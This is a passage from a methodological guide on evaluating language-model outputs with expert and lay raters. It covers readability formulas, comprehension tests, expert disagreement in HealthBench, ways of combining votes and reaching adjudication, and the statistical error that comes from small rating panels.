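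The study also needed a third check, comparing the model's claims with users' diary data. Users rated the fit with their situation at 3.90, but when two developers checked a sample of the claims, 21 percent didn't match the diaries. The specialists couldn't have caught these errors because privacy rules barred them from seeing the diaries.

### Readability formulas

A readability formula estimates difficulty from features that a program can count. Two of the best known use the average length of sentences and the average number of syllables per word:

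Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Flesch-Kincaid grade level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A higher Reading Ease score means easier text. The grade level estimates the year of US schooling a reader needs. A passage of 100 words, 5 sentences and 160 syllables has 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word. Its Reading Ease is 206.835 − 20.3 − 135.36, or about 51. Its grade level is 7.8 + 18.88 − 15.59, or about 11.

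Formulas are free to use and always give the same text the same score, but they don't measure meaning, word order or what the reader already knows. The pg_wal advice has a Reading Ease of about 69, counting the folder's name as three syllables. Changing "Delete everything in that folder" to "Delete nothing in that folder" reverses the instruction and raises the score to 71. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score. Explaining a technical term can even make a text score as harder to read, because it lengthens the sentence.

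*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) tested eight readability formulas against people's ratings of reading ease. The ratings came from *Know Your Audience* (2024) and covered 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. Experts wrote some of the summaries and GPT-3 wrote the others. The table gives the correlations, with signs adjusted so that a positive number means the formula and the readers tended to agree.

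| Measure | Correlation with readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 0.16 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |
| Five language models | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Flesch-Kincaid did poorly, yet it was the most popular measure in the papers on plain-language summaries that Cachola and colleagues surveyed. Most of the formulas put one summary at college level or above, although readers gave it 4.05 out of 5. The summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that this was a very serious lung disease.

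The sample is too small to rank the formulas precisely. Even if all 60 summaries were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about −0.10 to 0.40 for Flesch-Kincaid and 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale-Chall. The language models' figures are also slightly too high because they come from the best of three prompts tried on the same summaries.

A larger collection of texts shows the same weakness. In *Readability Controllable Biomedical Document Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2022) gathered 28,124 biomedical papers whose authors had written both a technical and a plain summary. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 15.0 for the technical summaries and 14.8 for the plain ones. For reviews published by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, the plain summaries scored as harder to read than the technical abstracts (12.7 against 11.8). A formula can help a writer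 find overlong sentences, but its score is weak evidence that readers will understand the text.

### Readers' ratings

Ratings can reflect things that formulas leave out, but they depend heavily on who gives them. Luo and colleagues asked four experts with medical degrees and four laypeople to rate the readability of summaries of ten papers. Some summaries came from the papers themselves, and others came from a model the researchers had trained to write both technical and plain-language summaries.

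| Average readability (1 to 5) | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Technical summaries by the papers' authors | 4.90 | 3.37 |
| Plain summaries by the papers' authors | 4.83 | 4.43 |
| Technical summaries by the model | 4.50 | 3.83 |
| Plain summaries by the model | 4.45 | 3.90 |

The experts scored the technical and plain summaries almost the same, while the laypeople found the plain ones more than a point easier. People who know a subject fill in missing definitions from memory, often without noticing that the text left them out. A database administrator who reads "write-ahead log" already knows what it is for. Asking her to imagine being a shop owner only partly helps, because she would have to work out which of the things she knows would be unfamiliar to him.

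The laypeople's scores also showed that the model had hardly simplified anything, since they found its plain summaries only 0.07 points easier than its technical ones. The experts saw almost no difference between plain and technical summaries, whether the authors or the model had written them, so their scores could not have shown that the authors had succeeded in simplifying and the model had not. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only four raters per group and ten papers. The laypeople all had degrees and could read academic English, so other members of the public might have found the technical summaries even harder.

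The two groups might have differed in strictness as well as knowledge. In *JRE-L*, Jiang, Shi and Luo (2025) avoided that problem by having the same four people, two from computer science and two from biomedicine, rate popular science articles inside and outside their own field. The raters gave GPT-4's articles an average readability score of 3.80 inside their field and 3.40 outside it. Scores for the other three sources, including human writers, were 0.15 to 0.30 points lower outside the raters' field.

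However, the order of the four sources stayed the same, which suggests that experts can sometimes rank systems by readability even if they overestimate how easy the texts are for others. All the articles in that study were meant for a general audience, whereas the experts in Luo and colleagues' study had to compare texts with and without specialist language, a comparison in which their knowledge matters most.

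### Comprehension tests

A readability rating records how easy a text felt, but readers can feel that they understand a text when they don't. A comprehension test checks whether they can say what it means. For a technical recommendation, the most useful test question is what action the text recommends.

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) compared readers' ratings of summaries with their comprehension. They took 50 research abstracts, each with a human-written plain summary, and had GPT-4 write six more versions. The 150 participants, none with medical training, read summaries without knowing who had written them. For each summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results, and rated qualities such as simplicity and coherence.

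No GPT-4 version differed significantly from the human summaries in rated simplicity or coherence, but readers of the human summaries answered significantly more questions correctly. Readability formulas wrongly scored every GPT-4 version as easier than the human one. A recall test found no significant difference. All versions of a summary had the same questions, so a version could lose marks for leaving out a detail as well as for explaining it badly.

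Among the more careful responses, when a reader's simplicity rating was one standard deviation higher, the share of correct answers was about 4 percentage points higher. This relationship was too weak to identify which summaries people understood better from their ratings.

A much larger experiment found that simplifying a text can raise readers' confidence more reliably than their understanding. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. The 31 texts covered six subject areas, and the researchers excluded people with a background in the area they would read about. With the text still in view, readers of the originals answered 44.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 48.2 percent for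 readers of the simplified versions. On scales from −2 to 2, simplification raised confidence by 0.24 and perceived ease by 0.33.

The change in accuracy varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points for biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. The overall gain was only 3.9 points, so accuracy in the remaining two areas, biology and literature, must have fallen by about 2 points on average. That fall may be due to chance, but readers of the simplified texts were significantly more confident in both areas. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that improved confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

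Results with a newer model are more favourable. In Chan and colleagues' study, participants understood personalised summaries by GPT-5.2 better than summaries written by experts for Cochrane, and rated them higher. But participants had first asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research, which may have taught them some of the answers. They also always read the expert-written summaries first. The study shows that the whole process helped, but not that GPT-5.2 writes clearer summaries than experts. Some ways of personalising the summaries also increased the risk of invented content, which can still be easy to understand.

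### Writing the test

For the pg_wal advice, a test could ask owners what they would do first, which files they would delete and what they would do every week. Evaluators should mark the answers against the text, even where the text is wrong. An owner who would delete "everything in pg_wal" has understood the advice, so the text passes on readability even though the administrator fails it on accuracy. Evaluators should tell participants afterwards what was unsafe, since some may remember the advice and use it.

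Domain experts should help decide what a reader needs to take away, but they may not agree. When three medical annotators in Chan and colleagues' study picked the best questions from the same lists of ten, their choices overlapped by only 41 percent, and they settled the differences by discussion. Experts can make the task easier by starting with the actions that would cause harm if a reader got them wrong.

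In three pilots, Guidroz and colleagues found that many written answers were too short to show what the person had understood, and that long texts turned the test into a search for the right passage. The search matters less when testing technical recommendations, since an owner repairing a server will have the instructions open and needs to find the right step. Short written answers are harder to avoid, but someone could watch the owner work through the task on a test server.

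Comprehension tests need many answers to detect small differences. Evaluators would need about 2,500 independent answers for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 44 to 48 percent in correct answers. Detecting a rise from 60 to 75 percent would take about 150 for each version. Several answers from the same reader provide less information than the same number from different readers.

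### A case: reports on machine faults

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects faults in bearings, the parts that let a machine's shaft turn smoothly. A separate program diagnoses the fault from vibration measurements, and a language model turns the evidence into a report for maintenance staff. The researchers compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. One worked from detailed instructions, and the other had additional training on example reports.

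Three specialists in vibration analysis and machine maintenance scored 100 pairs of reports. They saw the two reports in each pair side by side, in random order, and did not know which version had written each one.

| Average score (1 to 5) | Detailed instructions | Additional training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | 3.54 | 4.50 | 0.96 |
| Readability | 3.64 | 4.51 | 0.87 |
| Actionability | 3.83 | 4.48 | 0.65 |

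Actionability meant that the recommendations were specific and suited to the severity of the fault. Readability meant that the report was clear and well organised for maintenance personnel. The specialists therefore had to judge whether a report would be clear to people who might know much less about vibration analysis than they did.

The training may have improved both accuracy and readability by nearly a point. But the averages would be the same if the trained model's professional tone had raised every score by 0.8 points and the real gains were only 0.16 for accuracy and 0.07 for readability. Scoring the reports side by side may have made such an overall increase more likely, because a specialist who preferred one report could score it higher on all three questions.

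Separate checks show that accuracy did improve. In 200 reports from each version, the share containing a claim that the evidence didn't support fell from 12 to 2 percent, and the share with an invented quantity fell from 6 percent to zero. But these reductions can't explain the whole gain in the accuracy score. They would have raised the average by only 0.64 points even if no report had both faults and each fault had lowered a report's score by the maximum 4 points.

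The rest may reflect better technical reasoning. The specialists praised the trained model's precise terminology and its explanations of the physical evidence, but that terminology could make a report harder to read for a technician who doesn't know it. Every report from both versions followed the required format, so layout can't explain the higher readability scores. Chen and colleagues counted unsupported claims but had no comparable independent check on readability.

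A second group of raters could score readability separately. Maintenance technicians would each read one version of a report, say what they would do next and rate how easy it was to follow. Most could not check the vibration analysis, so better analysis would be less likely to raise their readability scores. If the technicians found the trained model's reports easier to follow and more often identified the recommended action, the gain in readability would be real. If they did equally well with both versions, the specialists' higher scores would more likely reflect an overall impression or their own taste in reports.

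The technicians' scores wouldn't show whether good writing had raised the specialists' accuracy scores. To test that, an editor could reword some reports clumsily without changing any claim, and different specialists could score the two versions. Any consistent difference in accuracy scores would come from the wording.

### When the intended readers are experts

Experts should judge the readability of texts written for experts, provided they do the job the text is for. An on-call engineer doesn't need a definition of a write-ahead log, and a page of background would delay the repair. A database researcher may be a poor substitute for that engineer as a rater.

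Reading ease depends partly on how well the reader knows the topic, which a readability formula can't reflect because it gives a text the same score for every reader. In *Know Your Audience*, readers rated machine-written summaries at three levels of complexity and reported their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 5. Among the least familiar readers, the simplest version had a clear advantage in reading ease over the most complex one, estimated at 1.65. The advantage was 0.66 at the next level of familiarity and close to zero at the top two.

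*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) defines clarity by the reader's vocabulary in its guidelines for scoring summaries that clinicians use. A summary gets the lowest clarity score if its terminology is unfamiliar to the target user and the highest if its language is completely familiar. Brevity has its own scale, so a summary can lose marks for repetition even when every sentence is clear.

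The halo effect is a greater risk when the same experts can judge both accuracy and readability. Half the panel can score a text's accuracy while the other half scores its readability, and the two groups can swap roles for the next text. The readability group can also do a timed task, such as finding the first command to run. If one person must score both, they should rate readability before checking the facts, so that any mistakes they find don't affect the readability rating.

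### When plain wording removes a needed qualification

Simplifying a text can make it less accurate. *Making Science Simple* (2022) describes BART's plain-language summaries of papers from eLife, a life sciences journal. Two domain experts found the language suitable for lay readers, but sometimes so simplified that it could mislead them.

When an edit makes technical advice easier to read but less accurate, it has often dropped a condition. Suppose a server keeps archived copies of its log files, and an answer says, "You can delete archived log files that are older than the oldest backup you might need to restore." An editor shortens this to "You can delete archived log files." The Reading Ease score rises from 76 to 88, and readers would probably find the sentence easier too. But a server owner who follows it may delete files needed to restore the latest backup.

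A domain expert therefore has to check the simplified version, even if the original passed. The expert decides which conditions must stay, and the editor looks for a clearer way to state them. Here, two sentences would do: "Keep every archived log file made since the start of the oldest backup you might need. You can delete the older ones." Evaluators can then ask owners which files they would keep. If many owners still miss the condition, the text needs another revision, even if they say it was easy to read.

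## When experts disagree

Any competent administrator would reject the advice to empty pg_wal, but experts disagree about many less obvious recommendations. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), pairs of physicians agreed on the correctness of 80 to 89 percent of answers, depending on which model wrote them, with an average kappa of 0.61. Physicians in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) agreed 77 percent of the time on one set of cases and 88 percent on another. Expert scores used as a standard therefore contain errors, and it is worth finding out why the scores differ before combining them.

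### Where HealthBench's physicians split

HealthBench tested whether an automated grader marks answers as physicians would by having physicians mark some too. Each physician read a conversation, a model's answer and one of 34 general criteria, on matters such as emergency referrals, and recorded whether the answer met the criterion. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Because 77 percent of all marks were "met", that corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37.

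The developers suggested several causes, including vague criteria and differences in speciality, but didn't measure how much each one mattered. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to do so with a model that treats each mark as a sum:

mark = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

| Source | Share of variance in marks | Meaning |
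|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others overall |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything particular to the case |

Differences in how strictly physicians judge explain very little of the disagreement here. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Reviewers' characteristics also mattered little in a much larger set of expert scores. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway and found that most of the factors they tested had small effects.

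The remaining 81.8 percent includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, such as when both physicians pass one answer and both fail another, because the model has no separate term for the case. The split rate gives a rough estimate of each part. With yes-or-no marks, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians differ, or about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. By this estimate, about 59 of the 81.8 percentage points come from physicians marking the same case differently, and about 23 come from real differences between cases.

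The criterion's share, 15.8 percent, is also uncertain. It halved when Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician reads each criterion, while the remainder stayed the same. Some of that share may therefore reflect different readings of the same words. The criterion explained even less of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, between 3.6 and 6.9 percent.

Physicians agreed most on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split most on borderline ones. This pattern is partly a result of how quality was measured, which was by the share of "met" marks from the same physicians. If two physicians split, the share is automatically 50 percent. When the researchers left out the case they were trying to predict, quality still helped predict splits, but it explained only about 3 percent of the variation in them.

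In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on labels for some of the questions. The labels recorded whether any uncertainty came from missing context or ambiguous wording, or only from medicine itself.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
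| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagreed more than twice as often when the question was unclear, but genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for medical uncertainty runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. One possible reason for the lack of a clear effect is that physicians can still agree that an answer should admit when the evidence is unsettled. The comparison doesn't appear to adjust for the criterion being judged, and unclear questions may have had criteria that are harder to apply. The labels explained only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement.

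Three features of the data limit the conclusions it supports. Exactly two graders scored 94 percent of cases, so when they disagreed, there is no way to know which side most physicians would have taken. No physician graded the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate lasting differences of opinion from momentary inconsistency. The finding that a physician's speciality made no difference is also weak, because the researchers had to guess each physician's speciality from the cases they graded, and on average only 42 percent of those cases belonged to the speciality inferred.

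Evaluators can't easily predict which texts will divide their experts. Given one case that experts disagreed on and one they agreed on, a model using features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion identified the disputed case 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In practice, evaluators have to collect at least two independent scores per text to find the disputed ones.

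### Finding the cause of a split

Scores alone don't show why two experts disagree. Evaluators can ask each expert to quote the passage that decided the score and give a reason, before either sees the other's answer. Suppose a model tells a shop owner to free up disk space by deleting last month's backups, and one administrator passes the advice while another fails it. The table lists five possible explanations for their disagreement.

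| Cause | In this example | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread guidelines | One thought that only false statements count as errors, not unsafe advice | They agree on the facts, and other splits involve the same rule | Clarify the rule with an example, then rescore the affected texts |
| Missing case information | One assumed that a newer backup exists, the other that it doesn't | Their reasons contain "if" or "assuming" | Supply the fact, or have both mark "cannot judge" |
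| Different tolerance of risk | Both assumed a newer backup, but one wouldn't rely on it untested | They name the same danger, and one is stricter on similar texts | Decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and report any remaining split |
| Missed error | One overlooked that the command also deletes this week's backup | The expert changes the score on seeing the passage | Have someone check every flagged passage |
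| Open question in the field | They disagree about how long any small business should keep backups | Each can cite a credible source | Record both views, and check whether the answer presents the matter as settled |

Missing information is a good first thing to look for when experts disagree, because it is easy to supply and the HealthBench results suggest that it matters. If the missing fact is unavailable, a sound answer might tell the owner to check for a newer backup first, and the experts can score whether the answer does this.

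Vague guidelines tend to produce disagreement on particular questions. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 supportive conversations. The median weighted kappa was 0.77 for whether a reply offered practical advice, which is visible in the text, but 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. If clearer instructions fix the problem, agreement should also rise on new texts, as it did in *FactPICO* (2024), a study of plain-language medical summaries. After the evaluators received more detailed instructions and discussed their disagreements, they also agreed well on 15 documents they hadn't discussed.

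Even similarly trained experts can apply very different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 answers by four models to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists had practised together for 90 minutes, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores was only 0.09 to 0.30 on eight scales. They disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

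The least reliable scale measured whether an answer made the model's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the second gave a 4, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

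Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of professional values that better measurement can't remove. That seems too pessimistic for this scale, because a yes-or-no question about whether the answer contains the reminder would probably bring the scores together, although someone would still have to decide whether to require one. It is harder to write a yes-or-no question about how firmly a model should steer a suicidal person towards emergency help. The small physician effect in HealthBench doesn't contradict these results, because it measures overall strictness on yes-or-no criteria and can be small even when two experts differ greatly on one scale.

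Experts can appear to disagree when some of them have only missed an error. In *Concept Annotation for Intelligent Textbooks* (2020), experts who marked the concepts in a textbook had low agreement, mainly because they had overlooked concepts that they agreed should be marked. To address this, the researchers had each expert finish alone and then look through the others' marks for missed concepts.

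A single rater can miss most of the errors in a long answer. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for errors in 541 chatbot answers to medical questions. Other medical experts then adjudicated the sections on which these raters disagreed with each other or with a language model. Measured against the adjudicated results, a single rater found 21 percent of the errors, though 87 percent of the errors that raters flagged were real. All three groups, including the medical professionals, found a low share of the errors.

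The 21 percent figure may make the raters look worse than they were. Adjudicators sometimes counted missing information and bad citations, which the original instructions had largely left out, and they read the comments on each flagged passage, which could have swayed them. But the figure excludes errors that everyone missed. Many of the disputed errors were serious. The adjudicators found a major error in 35 percent of their initial judgements, which they made before reading the comments.

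### Averages and votes

The simplest way to combine experts' scores is to take the mean. This works well when experts differ by small, random amounts, but it can hide a serious objection. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 have the same mean as 4, 4 and 3, even though the expert who gave the 1 may have found a command that destroys data.

Another common method is a majority vote, which *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) used to turn three physicians' verdicts into a reference. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), majority voting assumes that raters are equally skilled and make errors at random. Even when both assumptions hold, majority voting is a poor way to find errors that are easy to miss.

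Suppose three experts each have a 0.6 chance of catching a given error, independently of one another. The chance that at least two catch it is

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

Suppose each expert also has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a sound answer.

| Rule for failing an answer | Errors caught | Sound answers wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
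| One expert working alone | 60% | 5% |
| At least two of three flag it | 65% | 0.7% |
| At least one of three flags it | 94% | 14% |

The majority rule nearly eliminates false alarms but catches barely more errors than one expert would. Failing every answer that any expert flags catches most errors but rejects one sound answer in seven. It is better to have a reviewer recheck each flagged answer. If 100 of 1,000 answers contained an error, the experts would flag about 222 answers, including 94 of the faulty ones. If the reviewer then judged 90 percent of the flagged answers correctly, the process would catch 84 errors and wrongly fail about 13 sound answers, compared with 65 and about 7 under the majority rule.

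Real experts aren't independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. If each expert catches half the errors with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.6. A majority of three then catches 59 percent, slightly fewer than one expert alone, and at least one expert catches 83 percent. When experts usually miss an error, a majority is less likely to catch it than a single expert. With Cecil and Freedman's figure of 21 percent and independent raters, a majority of three would catch 11 percent of errors, and at least one would catch 51 percent.

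*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports a real example from medical imaging. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Working alone, each specialist found between 74 and 82 percent of the cases that the panel ultimately judged moderate or worse. A majority vote found 88 percent, and the other 12 percent were identified only through discussion. The specialists' individual rates were higher than in the invented example, so voting helped more. However, the specialists were measured against their own consensus, so these figures can't show whether that consensus was right.

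### Does discussion improve accuracy?

Discussion reliably makes raters agree more. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts judged whether 222 texts were consistent with their sources, then discussed the ones they had scored differently. Their kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85. The increase shows that they settled most of their differences, but it doesn't show whether the scores they agreed on were correct.

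One test is whether separate groups reach the same conclusions. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four panels of experienced reviewers to score 25 applications for medical research grants. Three reviewers in each panel scored an application before and after discussion. Average agreement within panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.09 to 0.55, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10. On the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points on a nine-point scale (p = 0.051).

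Transcripts of the meetings show how this can happen. In one panel, three reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score given the concerns they had raised. All three changed to a 5, a worse score on that scale. The chair may have been right, but another panel's chair might have said nothing. The sample is small, but *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* reports that in earlier studies, too, discussion raised agreement within groups but not between them.

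Better evidence about accuracy comes from cases with known answers. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, recruited 2,941 clinicians to estimate patients' risks in seven written cases, for which guidelines or research supplied the correct estimate. Some clinicians revised their estimates twice after seeing the average estimate of four anonymous colleagues, while others revised alone. Accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points with the colleagues' estimates and 2.5 without them. The least accurate quarter gained most from the exchange, and the most accurate clinicians didn't get worse.

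Sharing judgements can therefore improve accuracy, though these clinicians never spoke to one another, and half the gain came just from thinking again. Their task also suited averaging, because a numerical estimate can be too high or too low. If only one expert notices a dangerous command, an average would hide what the others need to see, which is the flagged passage and the reason for flagging it.

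In some discussions, the person who objects does prevail. Three reviewers in *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* scored the strength of published studies, first separately and then by consensus. The consensus matched the lowest individual score in 21 of 27 cases and was one point higher in the other six. The researchers take this as a strong sign that discussion finds problems that individuals miss. But nobody checked the verdicts against an outside standard, so the strictest reviewer may instead have been the most persuasive.

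Evaluators can test whether discussion helps their panel by giving it a mix of sound texts and texts with planted errors, as in a qualifying test, and comparing the scores from before and after the discussion. In the main evaluation, experts should score alone first and then exchange written reasons without names, so that a senior colleague's opinion carries no extra weight. Keeping the original scores lets readers see how much the discussion changed them.

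### Adjudicators and splits that remain

If experts still disagree, someone else can decide. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two retina specialists took turns revising their grades, and each could see the other's grade and comments. If they still differed after three rounds, a separate senior specialist graded the image independently. *Thomson* (2026) recommends a neutral expert in such cases, so that the result doesn't depend on "whoever argues longer".

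Adjudicators can also be wrong. When Cecil and Freedman gave each of 114 disputed sections to two medical adjudicators, the pairs disagreed on 22. Adjudicators also need to verify the facts, and in 12 percent of their judgements they said they needed to do more research. The adjudicator should see the experts' evidence and reasons, but not how many experts took each side. Including a few false objections to sound answers would show whether the adjudicator accepts every objection.

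Adjudicators can also record how much each disagreement matters. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements about patients' records and noted whether each one would have affected a clinical decision.

Adjudication works well when one expert has missed an error or the experts dispute a fact, because one can show the other to be wrong. It works less well when they differ in how much risk they tolerate or when the question is open, because a senior expert's ruling would only replace two defensible views with a third. In those cases, evaluators can report how the experts split, for example "two of three administrators would let the owner delete the old backup", and give each side's reason. If they need a single verdict, whoever is responsible for using the model should set the acceptable level of risk before seeing the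 scores. Publishing the individual scores lets readers with a different tolerance for risk apply their own rule.

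## What a small panel can say about a model's overall quality

Most evaluations summarize a model's quality as an average score, such as 3.6 out of 5 for accuracy. A different set of questions would change that average, and so would a different group of equally qualified experts. With a small panel, the choice of experts can affect the average more than the choice of questions, however many answers the panel scores.

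### The error in an average

Suppose k raters all score the same n items, where an item is a question together with the model's answer. Statisticians treat each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item + rater + remainder

The overall mean is the average score the model would get if every suitable expert scored its answers to every relevant question. The item part is how far one answer lies above or below that mean, and the rater part is how lenient or strict one expert is. The remainder is everything else, including a rater's dislike of a particular answer and lapses of attention.

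If these parts vary independently, with variances Vi, Vr and Ve, the variance of the panel's average is

Vi/n + Vr/k + Ve/(nk)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly how far the panel's average tends to fall from the overall mean. Scoring more items shrinks the first and last terms but not the rater term, Vr/k, because a strict rater stays just as strict however many answers they score.

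The next table shows this calculation for a five-point scale, using invented variances of 0.8 for items, 0.15 for raters and 0.6 for the remainder. With a rater variance of 0.15, experts' individual average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.39 points.

| Raters | Items | Scores to collect | Vi/n | Vr/k | Ve/(nk) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.0080 | 0.0500 | 0.0020 | 0.24 |
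| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0500 | 0.0002 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0150 | 0.0006 | 0.15 |

Having three raters score 1,000 items instead of 100 takes ten times the work and barely changes the standard error. Having ten raters score the original 100 items takes only a third as much work as the 1,000-item option and cuts the standard error by more than a third.

An evaluator can easily miss the rater term by averaging the three scores for each of the 100 items and dividing the standard deviation of those averages by √100. This gives a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.24. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured the same mistake in evaluations that use automated graders and found that resampling only the items understated the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

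### Why three raters are worse than they look

The usual 95 percent interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. That multiplier is meant for cases where the evaluator knows the variances, but most evaluators have to estimate the spread between raters from the panel itself, and three raters are too few to do that well. With three, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed value. With ten, the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times.

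The t distribution allows for this. If all the uncertainty came from the three raters, the multiplier would be 4.30. With 100 items, a little of the uncertainty comes from the items, which lowers the multiplier to about 3.4 by a standard approximation. The margin of error is then about 0.84 points rather than 0.48, so with an observed average of 3.6, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 4.4. With ten raters, the margin is about 0.32.

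In the breakdown of HealthBench physicians' marks described earlier, the physician variance was 0.0043. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated it from 186 physicians, so the 1.96 multiplier is good enough. With three physicians and unlimited cases, the standard error is √(0.0043/3), or 0.038, which gives a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. Physicians marked about 76 percent of criteria as met on average, but a panel of three could plausibly have put the figure between 68 and 83 percent. The margin would be about 4 points with ten physicians and 2 with thirty.

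Strictness explains only 2.4 percent of the variance in single marks, where the details of the case matter far more. But averaging over many cases removes most of the case-level variation without reducing the effect of strictness. Using the rough split between cases and physicians given earlier, three physicians would contribute more uncertainty than the cases once the evaluation had more than about 75 cases.

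### Dividing a budget between items and raters

If experts can provide about 1,000 scores in total, the evaluator can choose how to spread them. The table gives the standard error for two arrangements, using the same invented variances.

| Raters | Every rater scores every item | Two raters score each of 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 (333 items) | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.15 (100 items) | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.17 (33 items) | 0.08 |

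When every rater scores every item, the best design has about Vi/Vr times as many items as raters, which here means roughly 14 raters and 70 items. Adding more raters than that leaves too few items. Dividing the items among the raters avoids this problem, and two scores per item are still enough to expose disagreements. The evaluator should assign items at random and vary the pairs of raters, so that nobody looks strict just because they were given the worst answers.

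The number of raters can matter more than the number of scores. With these variances, 25 experts who each scored one item, as the incident owners at Microsoft did, would give a standard error of 0.25, which is about as precise as 300 scores from three people.

Research on this trade-off has mostly used crowd ratings. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models, one deliberately made worse, using ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. In every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to detect the difference on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) describes cases where up to 100 ratings per item worked best for a fixed budget.

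The right split between items and raters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items help when the question is whether a model matches the majority view, and more raters help when the range of opinion matters. For toxicity, that range is part of what researchers want to measure. Whether it is safe to empty pg_wal is not a matter of opinion in the same way, so the advice to collect more than ten ratings per item doesn't apply directly to expert judgements of accuracy.

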